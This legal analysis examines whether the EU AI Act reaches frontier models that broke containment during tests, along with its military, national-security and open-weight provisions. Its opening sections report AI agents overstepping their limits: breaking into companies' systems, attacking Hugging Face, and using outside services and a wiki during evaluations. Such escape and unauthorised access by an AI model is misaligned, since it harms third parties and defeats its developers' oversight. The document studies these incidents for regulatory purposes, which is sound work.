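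On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google announced a similar case in September. One of its Gemini models had accessed three companies' systems during a test, apparently treating them as part of the exercise.

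Outside researchers uncovered two more OpenAI cases. In May, OpenAI agents used RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days that month and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI says its agents used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. Between May and July, other agents used a German wiki for developers as their own noticeboard. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

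### Which models were on the EU market

Two OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web identifies one as Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. A flagship is normally on general sale, so Sol was very probably on the EU market, provided it was released in Europe before the attack. The other model may have been unreleased.

Anadolu Agency lists three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Opus is one of Anthropic's ordinary commercial lines. Mythos 5 is restricted, but it shares a foundation with Claude Fable 5, which went on public sale in June. The tests began in April, so the date of each intrusion matters as well as the model involved.

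| Model | On the EU market? | Does the pre-market exclusion cover the test? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Sol | Very probably | Probably not |
| OpenAI's other model | Unclear | Yes, if it was a separate, unreleased model |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, once released in Europe | Only for tests before its release |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Arguably from June, through Fable 5 or European partners | Probably for tests before June; disputed afterwards |
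| Anthropic's internal model | No | Yes, unless it shares a pre-training run with a model on sale |

The Commission did not have a complete list either. In November it was still asking the two companies which models had caused the incidents, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

### The dispute over scope

Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That was on 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

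The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the questions on security went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

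Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel about these requests on 9 October, at a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the other subjects were external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, but did not name the companies.

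On the same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that lawyers disputed the Commission's power to investigate. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official counted the Hugging Face incident as such a case, and Euronews noted that it had affected customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays the interviews.

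Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model that its developer is still testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the powers but needs more support to use them.

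On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time specifically about the incidents. It asked about all cases in which models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had since changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission could open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

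These requests don't settle whether the Act applies to a model under test. Article 91 lets the Commission demand information from providers of GPAI models to check whether they comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic are providers because of the models they already sell. They can answer questions about a test without accepting that the Act covers it, but the Commission can fine them for incorrect or misleading information.

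### Escape as supply

The official's argument works only if something legally triggers the Act. For providers, the two triggers are placing on the market and putting into service, and both involve supplying something.

OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face, which neither asked for them nor used them and so was a victim rather than a deployer. Putting into service also requires a supply for the system's "intended purpose", and nobody has suggested that OpenAI intended the attack. Scannell is therefore right on this point, and the attack did not place the agents on the market or put them into service.

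The Commission might reply that the attack was not "testing", so the pre-market exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out. That may be correct, but an activity that falls outside an exclusion must still fall within Article 2(1) for the Act to apply.

The official's reference to an impact on the EU market resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, but that definition doesn't make a developer a provider. The rule on AI output used in the Union is not a much better basis for applying the Act, because a company under attack isn't "using" the attacker's output in any ordinary sense.

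Euronews reports that the Commission compares these cases to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Authorities can regulate how a laboratory handles a dangerous virus before anything escapes, but Article 2(8) excludes most of the equivalent work on AI from the Act.

### Testing in real-world conditions

The last sentence of Article 2(8) is more promising for the Commission. Under it, the pre-market exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent attacking a real company is plainly operating in the real world.

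Article 3(57) of the Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act. A typical example would be a company trying out a recruitment system on real applicants before selling it.

Article 60 sets the conditions for such trials of high-risk systems outside a regulatory sandbox (a supervised test scheme). The developer generally needs a test plan approved by the national authority and the informed consent of the people taking part. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These rules suit a trial of recruitment software but are hard to apply to 700 agents attacking a company that didn't know about the test.

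The Hugging Face attack does not fit the definition well. OpenAI meant to run the evaluation in an isolated environment, and the agents' intended purpose did not include breaking into someone else's servers. The evaluation also measured what the agents could do, not whether they conformed to the Act.

The Anthropic and Google cases come closer to real-world testing. A test connected to real systems by mistake takes place outside a simulated environment from the start, whatever the developer believes, and a court that looked only at what happened could decide that this is enough. But the definition also includes the tester's aim, and a developer that thinks it is running a simulation isn't trying to run a real-world trial.

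A developer's own compliance work might help the Commission show that a test meets the conformity requirement in Article 3(57). Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. If a developer ran a cyber evaluation partly to meet that duty, the Commission could say that the developer was checking conformity with the Act. The developer would answer that Article 3(57) concerns the conformity of AI *systems*, while Article 55 sets duties for providers of *models*.

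The Commission could also argue from Article 3(57) that an uncontrolled real-world test might count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service, because the article exempts real-world testing only if the tester meets the conditions for sandboxes or those in Article 60. The better reading is that a tester who ignores the conditions loses the exemption, so the ordinary definitions apply again. Under those definitions, a company whose agent escapes has not supplied the system, unlike a company that lends an unapproved system to a hospital.

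### If the developer releases the model later

If a developer brought the escaped model to the European market months later, the Commission could rely on its life-cycle reading of the Act to examine why the developer's containment failed during the test. The developer would object that Article 2(8) still excludes the test.

The Commission can argue more safely from Article 55, which requires a developer to assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks when it places the model on the market. Fortune (2026) quotes a Commission statement that lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks. An earlier break-in is strong evidence of both, so a risk assessment that ignored it would be inadequate on the day of release, even if the Act doesn't regulate the test itself.

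This argument would probably not give the AI Office a timely incident report. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", which is hard to apply to an incident that happened before the developer had any duties for the model. The argument also fails if the developer abandons the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that providers can say they have shut down a model and are using a different one.

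### If the model is already on sale

The Commission has a much stronger case with a model like Sol. Article 2(8) excludes testing only before a model reaches the market. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe in July, it owed the Article 55 duties as the model's provider during the evaluation. The Commission doesn't have to show that the escape was a supply, or even that it affected the EU market. The official who told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase therefore conceded more than the text requires.

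OpenAI could argue that it tested a different version from the one it sold. Developers often test a model with its safeguards switched off, or test a newer version that has had further training. The Commission's broad reading of "model" would normally cover both the tested and the sold version, and that reading is fairly persuasive when the only difference is a missing filter.

Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development and itself requires adversarial testing. This makes it difficult for a provider to argue that the article covers only the risks of a model in customers' hands, not how a laboratory runs its tests. A provider whose model attacks other companies during testing would also have a hard time showing that it has mitigated the risk of loss of control.

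The Hugging Face case is further complicated if the other OpenAI model was unreleased, because the Commission would then need evidence that Sol contributed to the attack. The agents cooperated so closely that it may be hard to say which model was responsible for what. The Commission would presumably argue that any substantial contribution from Sol is enough.

The Commission would also have difficulty imposing fines for the known break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models, because they happened before its power to fine GPAI providers took effect on 2 August. EU law does not normally allow retroactive penalties. The Commission would do better to rely on a failure that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the provider never corrected.

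It can also require changes for the future. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its provider has dealt with the safety problem.

### Serious incidents and reporting deadlines

Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

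- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A break-in doesn't automatically meet this definition. Nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face, and a platform for sharing models is probably not critical infrastructure. DN reports that the agents stole data and passwords. If these included Europeans' personal data, the incident might count as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The cost of repairing the damage might count as serious harm to property, but the Act sets no minimum.

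OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a post on a training company's blog, argues that the Act may not have required this. Article 3(49) does leave the question uncertain, at least if the attack exposed no personal data.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is clearer. It sets deadlines for an initial report, counted from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved:

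| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of a model's weights out of the company | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

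The signatory updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report no later than 60 days after that. The five-day category matters most here because the Act's definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches.

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so under the Code its initial report was due by 25 July. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI met that deadline. According to ABC Color, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed in September that a report had arrived but declined to say when. He was answering a question about the German wiki, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident and not the ones involving the wiki or RubyGems.

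Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. That interpretation is easy to defend for the wiki, since thousands of unwanted edits are a nuisance but hardly serious harm. The RubyGems case is less clear, because the researchers allege that the agents tried to exploit a security flaw and OpenAI says it has been unable to confirm this. If the agents only downloaded public information, OpenAI had little to report, but if they contributed to the disruption in May, it should probably have treated the case as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code.

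It's reasonable to count the reporting deadline from when a company learns of an incident, because it can't report what it doesn't know. But a company that monitors its agents poorly may not learn of an incident, and so not have to report it, for months. Virkkunen complained in Lisbon that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Article 55 partly addresses this by requiring providers to keep track of serious incidents as well as report them.

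### What a court would have to decide

A dispute would most likely reach court after the Commission fined a provider or ordered it to change something. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101.

If the case concerned Sol, the court would first have to decide whether the version under test was the same model that OpenAI sold in Europe, then whether Article 55 covers harm that a provider causes during its own tests, and whether any breach continued after 2 August. If the Commission complained about a missing report, the court would also have to decide whether a break-in without injuries or lasting disruption is a serious incident. It could answer all these questions without deciding whether an escape brings an unreleased model under the Act.

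A case about Anthropic's internal model would force the court to decide that point, if the model was separate from anything on sale. The Commission could appeal to the Act's purpose, which under Article 1 includes a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The court would have to weigh that aim against definitions that require a model to be supplied, and the Commission would probably lose. If it did, the AI Office could demand changes after a model on sale in Europe attacked a hospital in Lyon, but not after an unreleased model did the same. In the second case, the hospital would have to rely on other laws, such as those on computer crime and liability.

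## What falls outside the Act because it is military or national-security use?

The exclusions for testing and research cover AI that is not yet on sale or that serves only science. Article 2(3) also excludes AI systems already in daily use if their purpose is military, defence or national security. European armies have begun to buy models from companies that also sell them to civilian customers, so the Act may cover a model's civilian use but not its military use.

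### The wording of Article 2(3)

Under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law, and it does not affect member states' powers over national security, whoever they entrust with the work.

The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The type of organisation makes no difference, so the exclusion covers a system that a company uses to analyse satellite images for an army as well as one that the army uses itself. Because of the words "in so far", the same system can be outside the Act for one use and inside it for another.

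The Act can normally apply to a foreign system when someone uses its output in the Union. The end of the paragraph makes an exception for output that serves only military, defence or national-security purposes. For example, if an American contractor runs a system in Virginia and sends its analysis to the Polish army, the Act does not apply as long as the analysis serves only those purposes.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* explains how "exclusively" works when a system has more than one use.

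| Situation | Position under recital 24 |
|---|---|
| A company sells a system only for military use | Outside the Act |
| A company sells a system for both military and police use | The company must comply, but the army's own use stays outside |
| An army uses a system sold for civilian purposes | The army's use is outside, even if it modifies the system |
| Someone uses a military system for civilian or police work, even temporarily | Inside the Act, and the new user should make sure the system complies |

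A system's purpose is not always obvious. While the Act was still a draft, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked about soldiers who use facial recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission. Recital 24 partly resolves this by listing humanitarian purposes among those that bring a military system under the Act. Peacekeeping is closer to ordinary military work and is probably excluded. ECNL also asked about civilian staff on an EU security mission. Their civilian status doesn't matter under the final text, but someone still has to decide whether the mission's purpose is defence.

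### National security and the Court of Justice

The legal basis for the exclusion is Article 4(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, under which "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Court of Justice has rejected the view, often taken by governments, that this provision stops EU law from applying wherever they invoke national security.

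The leading judgments, *La Quadrature du Net* and *Privacy International* (October 2020), concerned national laws that made telecoms companies keep data about their customers' communications or pass it to the security services. Several governments argued that the EU's directive on electronic privacy could not apply because the laws protected national security. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the directive did apply, according to its *Press Release No 123/20* (2020). But it allowed a state facing a serious, genuine and "present or foreseeable" threat to order general data retention for a limited time, subject to independent review.

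In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) contradicts these rulings. She reads *La Quadrature du Net* as leaving only purely governmental activity outside EU law, whereas the Act also excludes private companies that work for security agencies. She thinks the case law would prevail.

That conclusion seems too strong. The Court was deciding how far an existing directive reached, and it did not hold that the EU must regulate everything companies do for security agencies. Lawmakers can regulate less than the treaties allow, and here they explicitly did.

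The rulings are more useful for interpreting the exclusion. The Court reads security exceptions strictly, so a government could not take a system for detecting benefit fraud out of the Act by calling fraud a threat to national security. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* adopt the Court's definition of national security. It covers activities capable of seriously destabilising a country's fundamental structures, such as terrorism, but not road safety or the running of the courts.

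Terrorism is harder to classify because preventing it is also police work, which the Act covers. The Court distinguishes a serious threat that is present or foreseeable, which concerns national security, from the general and permanent risk of disorder or crime, which concerns public security. Vogiatzoglou points out that a company can't apply that distinction when it builds a product because it doesn't know what threats its customers will face. The Commission's guidelines more simply place a system within the Act whenever the police use it for law enforcement. The Act also covers the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

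### An exclusion that names systems and omits models

The military exclusion refers only to AI systems, while the research and pre-market exclusions in the same article refer to "AI systems or AI models". A court could infer that lawmakers intended the difference. A company that sold a GPAI model to a defence ministry would then have to comply with Articles 53 and 55, even if every use of the model was military. Recital 24 does not resolve this, because it too mentions only systems.

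The omission may be accidental. The Commission's first proposal had no rules on general-purpose models, and ECNL's questions show that the draft already excluded military systems in early 2022. Lawmakers may have added the chapter on models later without revising the military exclusion. But courts interpret the adopted text, and the Omnibus left the paragraph unchanged.

A ministry would have a better argument under the general reservation for national security, which is not limited to systems. If the AI Office demanded test results for a model trained on secret intelligence, the member state could argue that the demand interfered with its responsibilities. After *La Quadrature du Net*, it would have to do more than assert this. The argument is good for a model that only the state's intelligence service uses, but weaker for a company that sells a military model to private arms manufacturers.

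Whether a contractor delivers a bare model or a finished assistant might also matter. The European Commission treats an interface as a component of a system, so a contractor that delivers a finished assistant is supplying an AI system, which the exclusion can cover. But under recital 97's integration rule, supplying the assistant would normally also place the contractor's own model on the market. Nobody has settled whether that rule still applies when the Act excludes the system.

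### A commercial model adapted for the French armed forces

On 8 January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, the country's leading model developer. CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* reports that Mistral will fine-tune models on defence data and run them on French infrastructure. The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI* reports that the contract lasts three years and that possible uses include transcription, translation and document analysis.

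Mistral also has civilian customers, such as the energy company TotalEnergies. Once it has placed a model on the Union market for such customers, it must meet the GPAI duties for that model, even if it also has a contract with an army. Article 2(3) exempts the army's use of a system from the Act, but not the commercial model the system is built on.

It is less clear what happens to the version fine-tuned on defence data. Under the Commission's broad concept of a model, any risk assessment that Mistral must do for the commercial model should also cover the military version. But the ministry would surely object to Mistral giving Brussels the details, and the general reservation would support that objection. So the AI Office can probably examine the commercial model thoroughly but learn little about the military version.

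The ministry's civilian work can bring an assistant under the Act. The agreement also covers public bodies under the ministry, including the aerospace research office, the navy's hydrographic service and the French atomic energy commission, whose full name in LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* includes alternative energies. If the ministry puts one assistant into service for both military planning and solar research, the Act applies because the assistant has mixed purposes.

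The Act imposes few duties for an AI research assistant. But if a defence ministry used the same tool to screen applicants for civilian office jobs, the high-risk rules on recruitment could apply from December 2027. The ministry could argue that hiring its own staff is a defence purpose, but this seems weak for an office job, since under the Commission's guidelines the exclusion depends on what the system is used for rather than who uses it.

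The French forces also use models without a contract with the developer. Since December 2024, the ministry has run an internal platform called GenIAl on open-weight models, and LeMagIT reports that the platform passed 100,000 users at the end of 2025. The developers of those models have the same duties as they do toward the rest of the market, but they may not know that the ministry uses their models.

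Commercial AI is likely to move further into weapons and command systems. France's arms procurement agency is rewriting its contract clauses to require open architectures that can incorporate AI from start-ups, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). Mistral is part of Arcadia, a command-and-control programme with the defence companies Thales and Safran. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that Arcadia failed to win European funding because it was considered too French.

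### A model trained only for defence

The military exclusion omits models, but this doesn't matter for most AI built for weapons because it is too narrow. Helsing, a defence company based in Munich, makes software for drones and fighter aircraft. A model that only recognises vehicles from the air or steers a drone is not general-purpose, so its provider has no obligations under Chapter V. The system that contains the model is excluded because it is military.

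The difficult case is a general model with a single military customer. A contractor might train a model on satellite images, intercepted messages and army manuals, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP, then sell it to one member state's defence ministry. The sale would be a commercial supply in the Union, and the model would be above the systemic-risk threshold. Read literally, the Act would require the contractor to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, secure it against theft and publish a summary of its training data.

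A court would probably not go that far, because publishing the summary could reveal what a country's intelligence services collect, which is close to the core of what Article 4(2) protects. The court could leave the model outside the Act altogether, or it could apply only the duties that don't expose secrets. The second approach fits the text better, because Article 2(3) does not mention models, but the Act contains no procedure for deciding which duties those are. A contractor can't be certain which approach a court would take.

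If the ministry trained the model itself, the problem would mostly disappear. A public authority can be a provider, as the European Commission has explained, but only if it places its model on the market, and a ministry that keeps its model to itself has not supplied it to anyone. The integration rule could apply only through the ministry's own system, which is excluded if its purpose is exclusively military.

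American developers also make versions of their models for defence. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national-security agencies. Selling such a model only in the United States does not place it on the Union market, so the Act wouldn't apply even without the military exclusion. If the model shared a pre-training run with a Claude model on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that the two were one model and ask about the risks of both. But some of its questions would concern classified work for the US government, and Anthropic would probably not answer them.

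### A defence system sold to the police

Suppose a company sells an army a system that recognises faces in drone footage. The sale is exclusively military, so the company does not have to meet the Act's requirements. Two years later it offers the same system to the police for finding suspects in crowds.

The company becomes the provider of a system sold for law enforcement and must make sure the system complies with the Act. Article 5 sets a stricter limit on the police, who may not use real-time facial recognition in public places except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

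The army might instead lend the system to the police for a weekend. Under Recital 24, the police, as the new user, should make sure that the system complies with the Act, and the Commission wants them to check before they use it. This would be difficult in practice because the army may have trained the system on secret data, and the police may have no way to find out whose faces were in that data.

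Critics quoted in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) think a check at this stage comes too late. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data or what assumptions they built in. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that procurement, certification and operational standards for military AI are mandatory in practice. He thereby answers the charge that nobody checks these systems, but a test of whether a system works in battle may not reveal whether it misidentifies innocent people in a city centre.

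The police can't avoid the rules by having an intelligence agency buy the system for them. But under the Commission's guidelines, an intelligence agency may use real-time facial recognition for national security, or pay a private company to do so. Article 5 could therefore bind the police but not an intelligence agency using the same software on the same street.

### Arguments for and against the exclusion

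Recital 24 gives separate reasons for excluding military and national-security AI. The military exclusion is based on the treaty and on public international law, which the recital describes as a better framework for decisions about lethal force. The national-security exclusion is based on the member states' sole responsibility for national security and on the operational needs of the agencies.

For military uses, international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, is a real alternative to the Act. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether new weapons would be lawful. That review suits an autonomous drone better than a general-purpose assistant that summarises intelligence, because the assistant may not count as a weapon or a method of warfare. National-security uses have no comparable body of rules, since humanitarian law does not govern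 domestic surveillance in peacetime.

Secrecy is a practical reason for the exclusion, because an AI Office that held test reports on every military model in Europe would be an obvious target for spies. But secrecy also makes it hard to know what replaces the Act, since outsiders cannot tell whether a country has unpublished military rules or none at all. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions across the countries it surveyed, and found that the military rules are often unpublished.

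*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) argues that the exclusion leaves AI's effect on global security largely unregulated. It proposes a separate European agreement on military AI that borrows the Act's risk categories. Such an agreement is more realistic than amending Article 2(3), because governments could keep inspections under national control.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) criticises the military reuse of commercial models whose training data contain personal information, and suggests that armies may need to keep their systems separate from commercial models. France is moving in the opposite direction. The Act will still subject the base model to some scrutiny, but Article 55 does not require an assessment of whether the model is accurate enough to help choose targets.

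The Act also does not control which safeguards an army asks a developer to remove. Besliu reports that Anthropic resisted pressure from the Pentagon to drop safeguards against the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If a European ministry made the same demand of its supplier for a system that served only an excluded purpose, the Act would do little to prevent it, and the developer's willingness to refuse would matter more.

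Governments could also stretch the national-security label. On Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou cites the scandal over the phone spyware Pegasus as a bad precedent and names border management as an area where governments might stretch the label. She also thinks that building systems solely for national security to avoid complying with the Act might not be profitable. She expects companies that supply both public-security and national-security users to need two versions, but they need a second only if national-security agencies want features that the Act forbids. Otherwise a company can sell one compliant system to everyone, and recital 24 leaves those agencies free to use it as they like.

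### The Council of Europe convention and the European Defence Fund

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has adopted a Framework Convention on AI, but it does little to cover these uses. The convention lets states leave out activities that protect their national security, and Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely. It does refer to states' other international obligations, including the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exception for national security. A person wrongly targeted by a security agency's AI could therefore bring a human rights case, but no one would have had to test the system before it was used.

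The EU has some influence over the joint military research projects it pays for through the European Defence Fund. These include FaRADAI, an 18-million-euro project on AI that adapts to military settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN, a 13.5-million-euro project to automate the response to cyber incidents on military networks. The Fund's founding regulation prohibits funding for lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over strikes on people.

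That condition applies only to projects that apply for the Fund's money. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Besliu that the Fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that". According to her report, no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to the AI once a project ends. Gambula points to shared European technical standards that national authorities can adopt, but each government decides whether to use them. Arcadia failed to win European funding. If France paid for it alone, it would not have to meet even the Fund's condition on autonomous weapons.

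## What can the Act do once a model's weights have been published?

Developers of open-weight models often don't know who uses them, as with the French armed forces' internal platform. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and change the model on their own machines, and the developer can't see or stop this. A developer that offers the download in the Union must still meet the Act's duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. But the Commission enforces those duties through the developer, which has little power over copies that other people hold.

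### What an open-source licence saves a developer

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, preparing information for companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content because, as the European Commission points out, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data.

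To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. Its licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. In the Commission's view, a licence fails this test if it:

- allows only research or non-commercial use;
- forbids redistribution;
- requires an extra licence from companies with more than a certain number of users;
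- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The developer may ask for credit and require modified versions to carry comparable terms. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular groups.

The developer can't charge for the model, even indirectly. A model fails this condition if its licence is free for academics but not for businesses, or if it is offered only on the developer's own website alongside paid advertisements. Requiring users' personal data in return for access also counts as payment, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. The developer can still sell optional support and premium versions alongside the free model.

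None of these exemptions applies to systemic-risk models. The Commission explains the exemptions partly by open models' benefits for research and innovation, and partly by the transparency an open release already provides. But publishing the weights doesn't show that anyone has assessed how the model could be misused.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, gives a different reason for the exemptions, arguing that the Act relaxes some duties because the developer has given up control over how people use the model. Lack of control is a good reason not to make a developer supervise every user, but a poor reason to exempt a dangerous model, since the developer had full control until it chose to publish. Teichmann warns that too broad an exception could leave a gap in the rules for powerful models.

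An open model can also lose its systemic-risk status as the field advances, because the Act compares its capabilities with those of the most advanced models. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that it no longer matches them. If the Commission agrees, the exemptions apply as long as the model has a suitable licence. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5–15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But a model's rank is an imperfect guide to its danger, since a model that can break into hospital networks can still do so after a better one appears.

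### Before the upload

The Act can do most about an open-weight model before its developer publishes the weights. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits signatories to completing a full risk assessment before they place a systemic-risk model on the market. The chapter lists a model's release strategy and its vulnerability to the removal of safeguards among the possible sources of systemic risk.

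Signatories to the Code must test their models at least as thoroughly as the attackers they worry about could, and check whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning. The safeguards must also suit how the developer plans to distribute the model, so a model could be acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download. If the risks are unacceptable, the signatory must not release the model until it has reduced them. One of the Code's examples of a safety measure is to give vetted users access first and withhold the weights initially.

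The developer makes this judgement itself. Under the Code, its report on the model is due by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can provide an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days after release. This delay does little harm with a hosted model, because the developer can still change the service, but people could download an open-weight model for three weeks before the full report arrives. If the AI Office then spent 20 business days on its own evaluation, a period the Code considers appropriate for most tests, seven weeks would have passed since the upload.

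The Commission has more power if the developer sells access to a hosted version in Europe before publishing the weights. The developer is then already a provider while the weights are still only on servers it controls or trusts. The Commission could order it to keep the weights private or to strengthen the safeguards before release. If the upload is the model's first release, the developer is not clearly a provider until the weights are public, when such an order is no longer useful.

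Even a well-timed order covers only the Union market. A developer could block downloads from Europe and publish the weights everywhere else, and copies would soon reach Europe anyway.

### What Article 93 orders achieve

According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request a provider to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- implement mitigation measures, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at Union level;
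- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores one of these requests, so they are orders in practice. It can request a measure only if it considers the measure necessary and appropriate, but Article 93 doesn't expressly require an evaluation before it requests a restriction, withdrawal or recall. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce systemic risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding.

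Providers also have procedural rights under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, according to a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. That exception would be important for newly published weights.

Article 93 doesn't define withdrawing or recalling a model, and Article 3 defines both terms only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means stopping it from being made available further along the supply chain. Recalling it means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. If the terms mean something similar for models, an order to withdraw or recall a model would have very different effects on a hosted service and on published weights.

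| Order | Hosted by the developer | Already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigate | All users get new filters or a retrained model at once | The developer can publish a safer version, but people can keep the old one |
| Restrict | The developer admits only vetted customers or blocks the Union | The developer can limit new downloads from its own page |
| Withdraw | The developer stops offering the model in the Union | The developer can delete its upload, but other sites' copies remain |
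| Recall | The developer switches the service off for users in the Union | The developer can only ask people to delete their copies |

Suppose a developer uploads a model on Monday and the Commission orders a recall on Friday. By then a bank in Milan has a copy on its own servers, a student in Lyon has one on a hard drive, and a website in another country offers the files for download. The developer can delete its upload within minutes and ask everyone with a copy to stop using or sharing the model. The bank will probably agree because it cares about its reputation and its regulators, but the student may never see the request, and the website's owner can ignore it.

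An open-source licence makes a recall harder, because a licence that meets the Commission's test has to let people redistribute the model. Copies hosted by others are therefore lawful under the licence, and many such licences don't let the developer cancel permissions already given. An open licence gives the developer of a systemic-risk model no exemption, so the developer could choose a licence that ends when the Commission orders a recall without losing one. That term would affect companies that follow licences, but not criminals.

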